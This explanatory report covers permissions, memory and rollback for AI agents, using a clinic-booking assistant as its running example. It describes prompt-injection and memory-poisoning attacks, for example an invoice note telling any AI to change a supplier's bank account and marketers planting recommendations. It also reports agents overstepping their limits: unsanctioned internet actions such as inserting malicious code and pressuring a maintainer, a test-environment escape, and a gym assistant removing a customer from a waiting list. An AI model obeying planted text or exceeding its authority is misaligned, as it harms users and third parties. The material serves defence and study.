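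Tests by the UK AI Security Institute in 2026 show what can happen when an agent's permissions are much broader than its task. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) reports that the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. One tried to add malicious code to a public software project, and another pressured a maintainer to approve a contribution. They could do this without breaking out of the test environment because their access was already broader than the authority the testers meant to give them. These were tests of hacking ability, so the rate of about one run in twelve is a poor guide to how often a booking assistant would misuse its access. But agents' access commonly exceeds their authority, and permission to use the internet is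 among the broadest they can have.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with less access manipulates into using its access for them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate this with the procurement agent whose accurate logs concealed an intrusion. The organisation had given the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and had checked these permissions only at deployment. Other agents had come to trust its output. The intruder only had to send the agent carefully worded requests through the compromised tool to make it do what the intruder couldn't do directly.

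The intersection rule helps if the software computes U for the person who made the request. The agencies' software-update agent deleted firewall logs for an insider who didn't belong to the privileged IT group. Software that checked the insider's permissions as well as the agent's would have refused the deletion. The procurement case is harder because the request arrives through a tool. Unless the software tracks where instructions come from, the request may look like the organisation's own business.

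Prompt injection also turns an agent into a confused deputy. The sender of the Northside email can't make bookings for the user, but the assistant can. Checking U doesn't help here, because the request for an appointment did come from the user.

Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. Muruaga's example is an agent that may read confidential documents and send email to outsiders. Similarly, the clinic assistant can read the mailbox and write free text into another organisation's booking form. A planted instruction could get it to paste a lawyer's letter into the form's reason field.

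Muruaga's system, the Agentic Principal Chain (APC), addresses this by remembering what the agent has already done in a session and refusing any action that would complete a forbidden combination. Each scope has four parts: permitted resources (R), types of action (A), classes of data (D) and forbidden combinations (X). When one agent hands work to another, the system computes the new scope from the first agent's scope and the second agent's role:

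S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The permitted sets can only shrink and the list of forbidden combinations can only grow, so an agent can't gain access by delegating. But this protection works only if the list is complete. In one test, deleting one forbidden pair raised the success rate of data-stealing attacks from 0% to 39.9%.

Malicious instructions can still pass between agents that each have little access. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) built a team of five agents to pay a firm's suppliers. The agent that read email couldn't pay anyone, and a payment needed two other agents. Alhindi then sent an invoice with a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. The note reached the coordinating agent, which could edit the list of payees, in 23 of 40 runs, and that agent changed the account in 7 runs.

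The remedy was to replace the email-reading agent with a small program, with no language model, that extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In 40 more runs, the note did not reach any agent. A similar program could extract the clinic's name and the type of visit from its message. It would not help with summarising the whole inbox, because the assistant needs the text itself for that.

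### Why a check at start-up isn't enough

By the time the assistant makes a booking, the user may have withdrawn consent or changed the task, or an intruder may have taken over one of the assistant's components, as happened to the customer-support agent that relied on cached decisions.

The agencies therefore want a central policy service to verify identity and authorisation for each request. In practice, software between the agent and its tools holds each call, sends the details to the policy service and releases the call only if the service approves it. In Muruaga's tests, 99% of these checks took no more than 0.24 milliseconds, excluding network delays. That is negligible compared with the time a language model takes to choose the next step.

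The agencies would also replace long-lived passwords and keys with credentials that expire when the job is complete, and require newly issued ones for high-impact actions. If someone steals the assistant's mail token at 9.20 and it expires at 9.30, the thief can use it for only ten minutes, even if nobody notices the theft. A key without an expiry date works until somebody notices and revokes it. Revocation can also be slow to take effect, because some services check only a token's signature and expiry date, not whether the issuer has revoked it.

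Short-lived permissions can expire before an agent finishes a task. The clinic assistant cannot act on its note to "check again on Monday" if its permission ends on Friday. The software could keep a credential over the weekend, or it could obtain a new one on Monday after checking that the user's permission still stands. Obtaining a new one is safer, but it requires a lasting record of what the user agreed to.

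The model doesn't need to see any of these credentials. Bhushan recommends that a gateway add a short-lived credential to a request after the policy check. *AI Identity* describes a vault that holds the real credentials and gives callers only references to them. A planted instruction can't make a model reveal a token it never received, but the instruction may still cause the model to request a harmful action.

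Finally, the agencies would prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. If the clinic assistant could add "send email" to its own scope, a planted instruction could make it add that permission and then send the email. The agencies would also prohibit agents from delegating without approval unless the delegation has an explicit expiry time and a record of who granted what. Otherwise, an agent might get around the ban on changing its own privileges by creating a helper with wider access.

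### Rules in the prompt and rules in software

To stop an agent from deleting emails, a developer can write "never delete emails" in its instructions or withhold the delete function. IMDA calls the first a prompt-layer control and the second a system-level control, and recommends the second where possible, especially for higher-risk actions. A rule in the prompt is text in the context window, so the model may misread it, overlook it or follow a planted instruction instead. Software that rejects every call to the delete function does so regardless of what the model has read.

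Another problem with rules in ordinary language, according to South and colleagues, is that terms such as "sensitive data" and "private emails" mean different things in different contexts. They suggest using a language model to translate a user's wishes into formal rules, which the user then reviews. For example, a user might allow access to the folders about one project but not to any financial folders, and the model would list which folders are allowed and which are forbidden.

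But some requirements can't be written as rules that software can check. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, works through the rules for a procurement agent. Software can easily check that a supplier is on an approved list, or that a person has approved any purchase above €5,000. It can't check in advance that a ranking of suppliers is "fair", so that requirement calls for human review and later audits. IMDA likewise accepts that a model may be the best safeguard against harmful content, which takes too many forms for fixed rules. Koch adds that checks during a run work best when the developer has already withheld tools the agent doesn't need.

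System-level controls can also have flaws. Alhindi notes that OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 through a fault in the package proxy, the environment's only route out.

### What the tested systems block

Most measurements of these systems come from *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark that gives agents everyday tasks in simulated services and plants an attacker's instruction in the data they read. It measures how often the agent achieves the attacker's goal, and how often it completes the user's task with and without an attack.

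*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a policy check between an agent and its tools. Each rule specifies a tool and conditions on its inputs, and the software blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, then proposes changes as the agent receives new information. For the clinic booking, the first policy might allow only a mailbox search for the clinic's name. When the clinic's message arrives, the model proposes also allowing a query for free slots and a booking at that clinic. This change needs approval because it expands the policy. When the query returns two free slots, the model proposes limiting the booking to those times, which narrows the policy and takes effect immediately. A logic solver, not a language model, determines whether a change expands the policy. A planted instruction might lead the model to propose allowing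 "send email", but the permission wouldn't take effect without approval.

Alhindi enforces permissions at a lower level, in seL4, a small operating-system kernel with machine-checked security proofs. The proofs don't cover the prototype's configuration. Each agent runs in isolation, and the kernel blocks any function call unless the agent holds a capability, an unforgeable access token, for that function. Muruaga's APC instead uses a gateway that checks scope, forbidden combinations, approvals and relevance to the declared task.

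| System | Test | Successful attacks, without and with the system | Effect on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent (Shi and colleagues) | AgentDojo with GPT-4o | 39.9% and 1.0% | Roughly unchanged |
| seL4 (Alhindi) | AgentDojo banking and Slack tasks with GPT-4o-mini | 48% and 7% | From 68% to 58% without an attack |
| APC (Muruaga) | AgentDojo; attacks with Claude Haiku 4.5, tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Data theft and unauthorised transfers: 75–100% and 0% | Down 13.9 points, or 8.6 with simulated approvals |

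The rows aren't directly comparable, because the models and attacks differ. Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool calls directly, so those results show what the permissions block without relying on the model to refuse them. In a separate comparison on matching tasks, Muruaga found that Progent and APC both stopped every attack, and their task completion rates were within two percentage points of each other.

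Shi and colleagues obtained Progent's 1.0% result with the system set to approve every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The logic solver can't prevent a bad expansion in that setting, so the result depends largely on the policy-writing model not proposing one, and is a weaker test of the solver than it seems. When a person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded.

The attacks that got past seL4 used only functions that the user's task needed. In about half of them, the agent had permission to send money so that it could pay a bill, and the attack used that permission to pay the attacker. Muruaga found a similar weakness in APC, where 12 of the 18 successful attacks created calendar events during tasks that already allowed that kind of change. A booking assistant is exposed to this kind of attack.

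Checking where a value came from can close part of this gap. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a system that does this, CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues. One model plans the task from the user's request alone, while another reads untrusted material but has no tools. Before every tool call, an interpreter checks the origin of each piece of data against a policy. The policy could block a payment to an account number that came from an email, or prevent the assistant from choosing a clinic based on an email.

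The planning model has to write its program before it receives any results, so it needs a description of their format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, reports that the agents could complete a reasonable share of their tasks only with full descriptions of the tools' outputs. It describes adding these as a modest, one-time job for each set of tools.

### What narrow permissions cost

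Alhindi's drop from 68% to 58% could be due to chance, because the test had only 37 tasks (p = 0.267). But a loss of around ten points seems realistic, given the losses Muruaga measured over 949 combinations of task and attack. An agent may fail a task because it tries a function it doesn't strictly need, is refused and doesn't find another way.

Other defences can reduce task completion more. *AutoDojo* tested PIGuard, a filter that looks for planted instructions, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4% with the filter in place. The filter stopped all of the standard attacks, but 8.2% of the attacks that the benchmark generated still succeeded.

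Approval prompts can recover some of the lost tasks. In Muruaga's tests, simulated approvals reduced the loss from 13.9 points to 8.6. But prompts also take up the user's attention, and South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people grant requests without reading them. Progent limits prompts to policy updates that expand the agent's permissions, which made up 6% of updates on AgentDojo. That share could be higher for an assistant whose user gives vague requests and expects it to work out the rest.

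The published results may also overstate how well narrow permissions work. Alhindi took each agent's permissions from the benchmark's solution to the task, so they were about as precise as permissions can be. A developer who sets permissions before knowing the task would have to allow more, and more attacks would probably succeed.

APC is also limited because its record of past actions covers only one session. It therefore allows an attack on an assistant with persistent memory to read data in one session and send it out in the next.

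## Permissions for memory: who may write it, read it and act on it

The other two permissions in the clinic assistant's log let it read and write its own saved memories. Neither limits which entries it can read or what it can save, so the software can supply every saved fact to every task, and the assistant can save a line from a stranger's email as easily as something its user said. Saved entries also connect sessions that a control such as APC examines one at a time.

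### From an email to a booking

Ding and colleagues divide the life of a stored item into ten stages. Six lead from an observation to an action, and four (update, forget, audit and rollback) follow once the result is known. The Northside entry skipped one of the first six, validation, on its way to a booking. Each of the six needs its own check:

1. Observe: the assistant reads the promotional message while summarising the inbox. The software should label the text as an outside sender's words.
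2. Write: the assistant saves "prefers Northside for all appointments". The software should check whether this source may state this kind of thing. A clinic can say when it opens, but not what the user prefers.
3. Validate: the new entry should wait in a quarantined part of the store until a check finds that its source is trustworthy and its authority current. The clinic assistant has no such stage, so the entry takes effect immediately.
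4. Organise: the software merges the entry with others into a profile. The profile should keep each entry's source and limits.
5. Retrieve: three weeks later, the user asks for an appointment and the software searches the store. It should return only entries whose scope covers this user and this task.
6. Act: the model picks Northside. Before the booking goes out, the software should check whether the entry may settle the choice or only inform it.

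Validation is often missing. In Ding and colleagues' collection of 435 works, 269 deal with retrieval and 200 with writing, but only 87 with validation, and most of those do it implicitly, by filtering search results. The literature search probably didn't cause this imbalance, since most of its rounds deliberately looked for work on governance. A simpler explanation is that many agents keep their memories in ordinary search databases, which make anything written to them available immediately.

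A memory entry needs to be checked more than once, because a correct entry can become false. In a benchmark by Chao and colleagues, cited by Ding and colleagues, agents often acted on outdated memories.

### What to store with a memory

To run these checks, the software needs more than the remembered sentence. Ding and colleagues write a stored item as

s = ⟨v, a, c, m, p, r, k, τ⟩

Here v is the content and τ is a timestamp. The other letters stand for the survey's six axes: authority (a), scope (c), mutability (m), provenance (p), recoverability (r) and actionability (k). Most memory systems represent only v explicitly. For three of the clinic assistant's entries, the full records might look like this:

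| Field | "Prefers morning appointments" | "Has migraines" | "Prefers Northside for all appointments" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance (p) | User's statement | Summary of a conversation | Promotional email |
| Authority (a) | User stated it as a preference | User mentioned it; no request to save it | None |
| Scope (c) | Medical visits | User's own health care | None |
| Mutability (m) | A newer statement replaces it | User can correct it | Locked in quarantine |
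| Actionability (k) | Preference | Evidence | Evidence of what a sender claimed |
| Recoverability (r) | Links to bookings that used it | Links to forms that included it | No links, because no action may use it |

The authority field for "has migraines" is the hardest to fill in. The user described the headaches but may not have expected the assistant to record them. This seems to be normal. Ding and colleagues report that Dash and colleagues audited 2,050 real memory entries and found that the system had created 96% of them without the user's explicit authorisation. A record therefore needs to distinguish what the user said from what the user agreed to store.

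Summaries can destroy the record of where each entry came from. If the software condenses twenty entries into a paragraph about the user, Northside may end up in the same sentence as three things the user really said, and the whole paragraph looks trustworthy. Louck, whose work the survey describes, therefore argues that content and lineage alone are poor grounds for trust, and proposes binding each entry cryptographically to its origin. Joshi and colleagues instead keep the original evidence unchanged and derive facts from it only after validation. Louck's approach depends on the origin signal being correct, while keeping all the evidence takes storage and time that, according to Ding and colleagues, no benchmark has yet measured.

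### Five invariants

An invariant is a condition that every operation must preserve. Ding and colleagues propose five for persistent state:

- Authority monotonicity: an entry may influence an action only under a current authority, which can narrow but never silently widen. If the user withdraws permission to use health details in bookings, "has migraines" must stop affecting them, even if the entry is still in the store.
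- Scope non-expansion: no operation may silently widen where an entry applies. A summary must not turn "prefers mornings for medical visits" into "prefers mornings", which the assistant might then apply to job interviews.
- Provenance preservation: a summary may shorten an entry but must keep enough of its history for someone to check and correct it. A profile that mentions Northside should still point to the promotional email.
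- Deletion propagation: deleting an entry must also reach everything the software derived from it, such as summaries and embeddings.
- Rollback traceability: every action must point back to the entries behind it. If "prefers morning appointments" turns out to be wrong, the user can then find the bookings that relied on it.

An agent has to enforce the invariants at particular stages. For example, it can check scope when it retrieves an entry, but it has to preserve provenance every time it merges or updates entries too.

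Ding and colleagues argue that these controls are justified once an agent both keeps an item and lets it affect something that matters. For state that is genuinely disposable, they accept the objection that the controls are excessive, since much of what most assistants store is trivial, many assistants serve one person who trusts them, and that person can overwrite a wrong preference. That seems a sensible place to draw the line, but an ordinary store holds items on both sides of it. The software has to tell them apart when it saves them, because a favourite greeting needs almost none of these controls and "has migraines" needs most of them.

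### Why cleaning the prompt doesn't cure poisoning

A filter on the user's request can't remove the Northside entry, because the assistant saved it three weeks earlier. The attacker didn't need access to the model or the memory store. In the typical attack that Ding and colleagues describe, an entry gets into memory through an untrusted channel and is later retrieved through a trusted one, which gives it authority it never had.

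*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes an attack on Google's Gemini in which crafted text entered the assistant's long-term memory and led to wrong answers weeks later. Sotiropoulos also points out that developers increasingly use memory, rather than further training, to adapt an agent to its work. Training is usually a controlled process that the developer can inspect, but memory changes while the agent is in use, and anyone who can get text in front of the agent may be able to change it.

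A poisoned memory can also affect an agent's later work, beyond the project or document it came from. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes MemoryTrap, a vulnerability that researchers at Cisco found in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. A user copied a software project, and the agent offered to install its missing packages. When the user agreed, malicious content from the project reached the agent's persistent memory and its hooks, which are scripts that run at set points in the agent's work. The content could then influence the agent in other projects and after a restart, although the user had approved only an installation.

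The malicious content was especially powerful because Claude Code placed user memories in the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model treats as highly trusted. Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. This limits what a bad entry can do even if it goes undetected, so it also helps against new kinds of attack. But a false entry can still mislead an assistant, which could book the wrong clinic even if it treated "prefers Northside" only as background information.

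Some marketers plant memories in AI assistants. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies to plant recommendations in assistants' memories. All were real businesses, in more than a dozen industries including health, finance and legal services. Typically, a web page offered a button to summarise the page with AI. The button opened the reader's own assistant with a prefilled prompt containing both the summary request and an instruction to favour the company in future. Free tools generate these buttons, so companies need little technical skill to add them.

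Microsoft counted attempts, so its figures don't show how many assistants stored a recommendation or how many users followed one. Success varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in its own Copilot. Still, the finding makes the Northside story fairly realistic. A private clinic that already pays for search advertising could see planting a preference as another way to advertise.

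These buttons also get around a simple provenance check. They put text in the box where the user normally types, so software that records only "user" or "outside source" would label the company's recommendation as the user's own wish. The record has to show whether the user typed the text or a link supplied it. The software could then still produce a summary when a link requests one, but it would not write to memory unless the user confirmed the entry separately.

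### Defences and their limits

The defences divide roughly into those that detect bad entries and those that limit what an entry can do. *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026) belongs mainly to the first group. It is an open-source program that sits between an agent and its memory store and screens every read and write using a set of detectors and a written policy. One detector keeps hashes of stored entries, so it can detect when someone alters the store without going through the program. This wouldn't catch the Northside entry, because the assistant wrote it in the normal way and its hash would be valid. A detector would have to flag the entry by its content, which looks like thousands of harmless preferences.

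No filter catches everything, and its mistakes add up when the results persist. PIGuard, the filter for planted instructions that *AutoDojo* tested, let 8.2% of the generated attacks succeed. That test didn't involve persistent memory, but suppose that a filter on memory writes missed the same share and that each attempt were independent. After ten attempts, the chance that at least one had got through would be

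1 − (1 − 0.082)¹⁰ ≈ 0.57

or about 57%. An attack that fails leaves nothing behind, while one success can affect every later session until somebody finds the entry. A memory filter as strict as PIGuard would also make an assistant forget things its user wanted it to keep.

A system that tracks where memory entries came from can block an attack without recognising it. Ding and colleagues describe one such system, Ouyang and Hou's MemLineage, which records how each memory derives from earlier ones and refuses actions that trace back to external sources. It would stop the Northside booking even if the sentence had passed through several summaries. Applied strictly, the rule would also stop the original booking, which relied on an email from the clinic. A workable policy therefore has to define what each source may contribute. For instance, the clinic's message could determine the type of visit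 but not which clinic the user prefers.

Users can also inspect the store themselves. Microsoft advises them to look through their saved memories, delete any they don't recognise and clear the memory after clicking a suspicious link. This is free and sometimes works. But a user who doesn't suspect anything has no reason to look, and Microsoft notes that people may not realise their assistant has been manipulated. If the system created most of the entries without asking, as in Dash and colleagues' audit, users also can't easily pick out planted entries by looking for ones they don't remember making, because they won't remember making most of the others either.

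### A true fact in the wrong place

A true memory can still do harm. The user of the clinic assistant does have migraines, and it is reasonable to tell a neurologist about them, but not to tell a hairdresser to explain why the user wants a morning slot. Ding and colleagues discuss such cases in terms of contextual integrity, the idea that information should flow only in ways that suit the context in which a person shared it. On this view, "health information is private" is too crude a rule, because a fact that is inappropriate to share in one context can be necessary in another.

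The survey describes CIMemories (2025), a benchmark by Mireshghallah and colleagues that applies this idea to persistent memory. It tests whether an assistant that remembers its user still shares information appropriately as situations combine. This is closer to everyday use than testing whether an attacker can extract a secret. The clinic assistant writes "migraine" in a booking form without being attacked, because the fact looks relevant and a field is empty.

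Better retrieval solves only part of the problem, because a model can still misuse the right documents. Ding and colleagues cite work by Xu and colleagues on "silent integration failure", which happens after retrieval, when sensitive or irrelevant memories shape an agent's behaviour although nothing in the current prompt calls for them. For a medical booking, the assistant might need to know about the migraines to choose the right kind of visit, but it could then leave the reason field blank or write "follow-up". A check on the outgoing form can enforce that, but a check on retrieval can't, because the assistant needs the information to choose the visit.

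If a user tells the assistant not to mention diagnoses in forms and the software saves this as another memory, the assistant may recall the instruction and still ignore it. Zhou and colleagues, also cited in the survey, found that agents violated users' earlier corrections most of the time, even when they recalled them. They propose turning corrections into rules that an agent must satisfy before it can finish an action. In the clinic example, software would compare the form with a list of the user's health entries and hold back the booking if it found a match.

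Another approach is to divide memory into categories, as Kirmayr and colleagues did for an in-car assistant that keeps each preference within a declared category. Such boundaries are easy to enforce, but the developer fixes them when designing the system. If a user asks the assistant to book a hotel, the software would withhold "has migraines" because a hotel isn't a medical service, yet the user might want a dark, quiet room. The assistant could ask for one without giving the reason, but only if some part of the system is allowed to read the health entry and pass on a less revealing request.

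The boundaries between users matter even more. If the clinic ran its own agent for all patients with one shared memory, a detail from one patient's conversation could appear in another's. A shared store also lets one user poison other users' sessions by chatting with the agent. The usual remedy is to give each user a separate store and have the software, not the model, select which one to open. This control is cruder than contextual integrity but much more dependable.

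### What the frameworks say about memory

The most detailed provision is criterion AGT.2.1 of the Australian Government's addendum. It advises agencies to define when an agent uses memory, what it may store and for how long, where the data may be hosted, and how to audit and purge it. It also advises them to protect memory from leakage and poisoning, keep stored data to a minimum, remove outdated information and set rules for handling contradictions. For the clinic assistant, such a rule might let a newer statement from the user replace an older one, but never let an email replace either.

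AGT.2.1 comes under the heading "Agencies should", while AGT.6.4 lists tests that Australian Government agencies must carry out. The tests cover how well agents update and manage stored information, whether they retrieve it accurately and how long retrieval takes. An assistant with the Northside entry in its store could pass the two retrieval tests by retrieving the entry accurately and quickly. The addendum mentions adversarial testing and data leakage under a different criterion, as part of a method that agencies can use.

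Memory and context poisoning is the sixth entry, ASI06, in OWASP's Top 10. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes it as corrupting stored context to bias later reasoning and actions. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the Top 10, recommends isolating and encrypting memory and validating data before storing it. Validation matters more for the Northside case, because encryption protects the store from intruders but not from an entry the agent wrote itself.

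A draft of the entry, GitHub's *Update ASI06_Memory_and_Context_Poisoning .md*, proposes a longer list of measures. These include requiring a source for every memory update, letting an agent use only memories relevant to its current task, setting shorter retention periods for sensitive data, and checking for unusual patterns of updates.

The frameworks from Berkeley and Singapore are also relevant to memory in general. According to Speeki's *Privacy and security risks in agentic AI*, the Berkeley profile treats privacy and security as a distinct, high-priority category of risk for agents. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) objects that the profile relies on an approach designed for single models. This objection has some force for memory, because six months of saved entries can change how an assistant behaves while its model stays the same.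 Singapore's IMDA prefers system-level controls. For memory, that would mean software that keeps health entries out of a booking with a hairdresser, not just an instruction to leave them out.

AGT.2.1 comes closest to covering the last step, acting on memory, when it tells agencies to define when an agent uses memory. But it doesn't distinguish between using a memory to inform an action and treating it as permission to act.

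### Why a preference isn't consent

In the original booking, the user asked for a follow-up visit, and "prefers morning appointments" at most helped the assistant choose between Tuesday and Thursday. Suppose instead that the clinic writes at night to suggest another visit, and a trigger starts the assistant. It finds the preference for mornings, the entry about migraines and a record of the previous booking. These entries suggest that the user would probably agree, but even a good prediction can't replace the user's actual agreement. The user may have decided last week to change doctors.

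Under the rule for effective permission, E = U ∩ G ∩ T, memory can help the assistant choose among the operations in E, for example by ranking Tuesday above Thursday, but it must not add anything to G, the set of things the user has allowed. T, what the task needs, is the difficult case, because people rely on an assistant's memory to fill in what they leave unsaid. An assistant can't interpret "Book me in at the usual place" without memory. The Northside entry also took effect by filling in something the user had left unsaid. A cautious rule would have the assistant fill such gaps only with memories that came from the user, and ask in all other cases.

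An agent can gradually come to treat a user's preference as permission. In their survey, Ding and colleagues describe how a liking for fast checkout, built up over many conversations, can become permission to skip confirmation before a purchase. This can happen without an attacker, and each step looks harmless, so a check on any one session would probably find nothing wrong. Tests of personalisation may encourage the problem, because agents score higher when they follow preferences more closely. According to the survey, no current preference benchmark rewards an agent for correctly declining to apply a preference that has spread beyond its original scope or whose authority has lapsed.

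Some users will want the assistant to book follow-ups without asking. Zhu and Cai distinguish lasting memory from lasting authority, and argue that an agent with recurring authority over live systems needs explicit renewal conditions, a way to revoke the authority, budget limits, checkpoints and audit records. The clinic assistant's software could store a permission to book up to two follow-ups at this clinic, expiring on 30 June. The saved sentence "user is happy for me to book follow-ups" would have no limit or expiry date, and a promotional email could plant the same sentence. Keeping permissions in a separate store that the model can't write to would prevent this.

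Asking the user is safer than guessing, but a poisoned memory can also distort the question. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, a poisoned memory influences an assistant to tell a finance employee that a supplier payment has passed its policy checks, and the employee approves a fraudulent payment. The clinic assistant might ask, "Shall I book your preferred clinic, Northside?", and a busy user might well say yes. If the request also showed that the preference came from a promotional email, the user would have a reason to say no.

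## Reversing actions: undo, rollback and compensation

Suppose the user says yes to Northside and notices the mistake the next day. The assistant can cancel the appointment, but some effects of booking it will remain. Northside may charge a fee and has already received the word "migraine", and another patient may have taken the slot at the user's usual clinic.

### Three classes of action

Some actions can be undone exactly. If an assistant writes a draft that nobody has seen, deleting it leaves everything as it was. For other actions, only a compensating action is possible, as when a railway refunds a ticket but keeps a fee. Some actions have neither, such as sending an email to a clinic once someone there has read it.

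Ding and colleagues explain that outside effects often can't be undone exactly because the agent doesn't own the system where they happened. Whether an action can be undone exactly also depends on time and other people, as a few of the clinic assistant's actions show.

| Action | Soon afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply to the clinic | Delete it (exact undo) | Delete it (exact undo, if still nobody has seen it) |
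| Send the reply | Stop it, if the mail service waits a few seconds before sending (exact undo) | Send a correction (compensation); if the clinic has already acted on the email, perhaps neither |
| Book Tuesday at 8.30 | Cancel free of charge (close to an exact undo) | Cancel for a fee (compensation); after Tuesday, neither |
| Cancel an existing visit | Book the same slot again (close to an exact undo) | Book a worse slot (compensation) |
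| Write "migraine" in the booking form | Ask the clinic to delete it (compensation at best) | The same, but more people may have read it |

The later column is worse because a deadline has passed or someone else has acted, and the assistant controls neither. So a developer who labels a tool "reversible" is partly guessing how soon someone will notice an error.

In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system without approval to reserve classes beyond the permitted timeframe. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse this. The gym's staff may well have been able to repair the list, but an agent that can delete an entry can't necessarily restore it. The customer who lost the place hadn't asked the assistant for anything, so they had no reason to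 check what it had done.

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is an early proposal for building undo into the software that runs agents. It argues that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than a proposed action, so an agent can act first and let its user check afterwards, provided the software can undo the action. Where it can't, the software should limit the possible damage, for instance by letting the agent read email but not send it. Acting first works only if the user checks the result in time. If an agent makes a booking at night and the free cancellation period ends early the next morning, the user may see the booking too late to cancel it for free.

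### Previews and delays

Previewing an action can avoid the need to reverse it. In a dry run, a service checks a request and reports what it would do, without doing it. Amazon's cloud service and Kubernetes, a widely used system for running cloud software, already offer dry runs to engineers. Patil and colleagues suggest that other services could use them to show people the result of an agent's action before it becomes final. A preview of the clinic booking would show the completed form, including "migraine" in the reason field. It wouldn't reserve the slot, though, so the booking could still fail after the user approved it.

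Software can also let the agent work normally but hold back its effects. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole task as one transaction, a group of steps that either all take effect or none do. The agent's changes to files go into a shadow copy, and its outgoing messages wait in an outbox. At the end, the software examines how the steps fit together, then releases everything or discards it. In one example, an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and posts the summary to a chat channel. Each step looks routine, and the leak shows only when the software traces the summary back to the logs. A similar check could trace "migraine" from the assistant's memory to the clinic's form while the form was still in the outbox.

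Delaying an action doesn't work when the next step depends on an outsider's reply. For example, an assistant can't plan a journey around an appointment it hasn't yet requested. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), a system that controls when agents' actions become final, therefore lets an agent make hotel and flight reservations immediately and receive the real confirmations. It holds back only the confirmation email, which it couldn't recall once sent, and tells the agent that the email is queued. If the trip falls through, it cancels the reservations and discards the email.

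### Checkpoints and version history

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state at one moment. *DeltaBox* (2026) makes checkpoints faster by saving only what has changed in an agent's files and running programs. Restoring one took 1.86 milliseconds on average. In tests on programming tasks where an agent explores many alternatives, the share of time spent saving and restoring states fell from 39–51% to 1–2%. At that speed, software can save a checkpoint before every step, not just before every session.

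A version history keeps a series of saved states, so a user can return to last Tuesday's file without losing the record of later changes. For files, GoEX uses the version-control system Git and confines the agent to a folder that Git tracks. For databases, GoEX can keep a transaction open until the user accepts the change, which guarantees a clean rollback but may make other users wait. It can instead complete the change immediately and have a language model write an operation that reverses it. This lets other users carry on working, but the reverse operation may be wrong.

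Neither method reaches beyond the systems that the software controls. If the clinic assistant crashes after booking a visit and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, the clinic still has the booking, but the assistant has no record of making it. It may then book a second visit. Ding and colleagues list such duplicates among the typical failures, together with the revival of authority that the agent has already used up. For example, the restored state may contain the user's consent to one payment, which the agent has in fact already made. Records of outside actions and spent approvals should therefore stay out of the rollback. (Undoing changes to the assistant's memory raises further problems, because of everything the software may have derived from an entry.)

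### The saga pattern

A saga is a method for reversing a series of steps that no single database controls. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem published it in 1987. Each step T has a compensating action C. If the third of several steps fails, the software runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order:

T₁, T₂, T₃ (fails), C₂, C₁

Suppose the clinic is in another city, and the user asks the agent to book the visit, a train on Monday evening and a hotel for the night.

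| Step | Operation | Reply | What the user has |
|---|---|---|---|
| T₁ | Book the visit, Tuesday 8.30 | Confirmed, number 118 | Visit |
| T₂ | Buy a train ticket for €40 | Confirmed, number 52 | Visit, ticket |
| T₃ | Book a hotel room | No rooms left | Visit, ticket |
| C₂ | Cancel ticket 52 | €35 refund | Visit, €5 loss |
| C₁ | Cancel visit 118 | Cancelled | €5 loss |

The order matters because the ticket is useful only if the visit takes place. If the software cancelled the visit first and the railway then refused a refund, the user would have a ticket for a pointless journey. In reverse order, with the refund requested first, a refusal would leave the user with both the visit and a way to get there.

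*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) automates this with a log of tool calls, which includes the confirmation numbers needed for the cancellations. When a step fails, RAC retries it if the fault looks temporary, then looks for an alternative, such as another hotel. If that fails too, it cancels everything. That could be wrong for the clinic trip, since the user might happily have stayed with a friend, and the 8.30 slot may be gone by the time they can say so. Perera and colleagues leave partial rollback to future work. Asking the user before C₁ would be a simple improvement.

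### Where compensation fails

*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that a compensation is a separate operation with its own permissions, dependencies and failures. In the clinic booking log, the assistant has permission to create bookings but not to cancel them. Applying least privilege to the task as the user worded it would therefore prevent C₁. A developer who wants reversible actions has to add permission to cancel, preferably only for bookings the assistant made, and keep it valid for as long as the user might want to cancel. Hardly anyone has studied this conflict. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, only 27 offer any rollback mechanism, and none measures whether an agent can reverse a tool's effects after its authority has lapsed.

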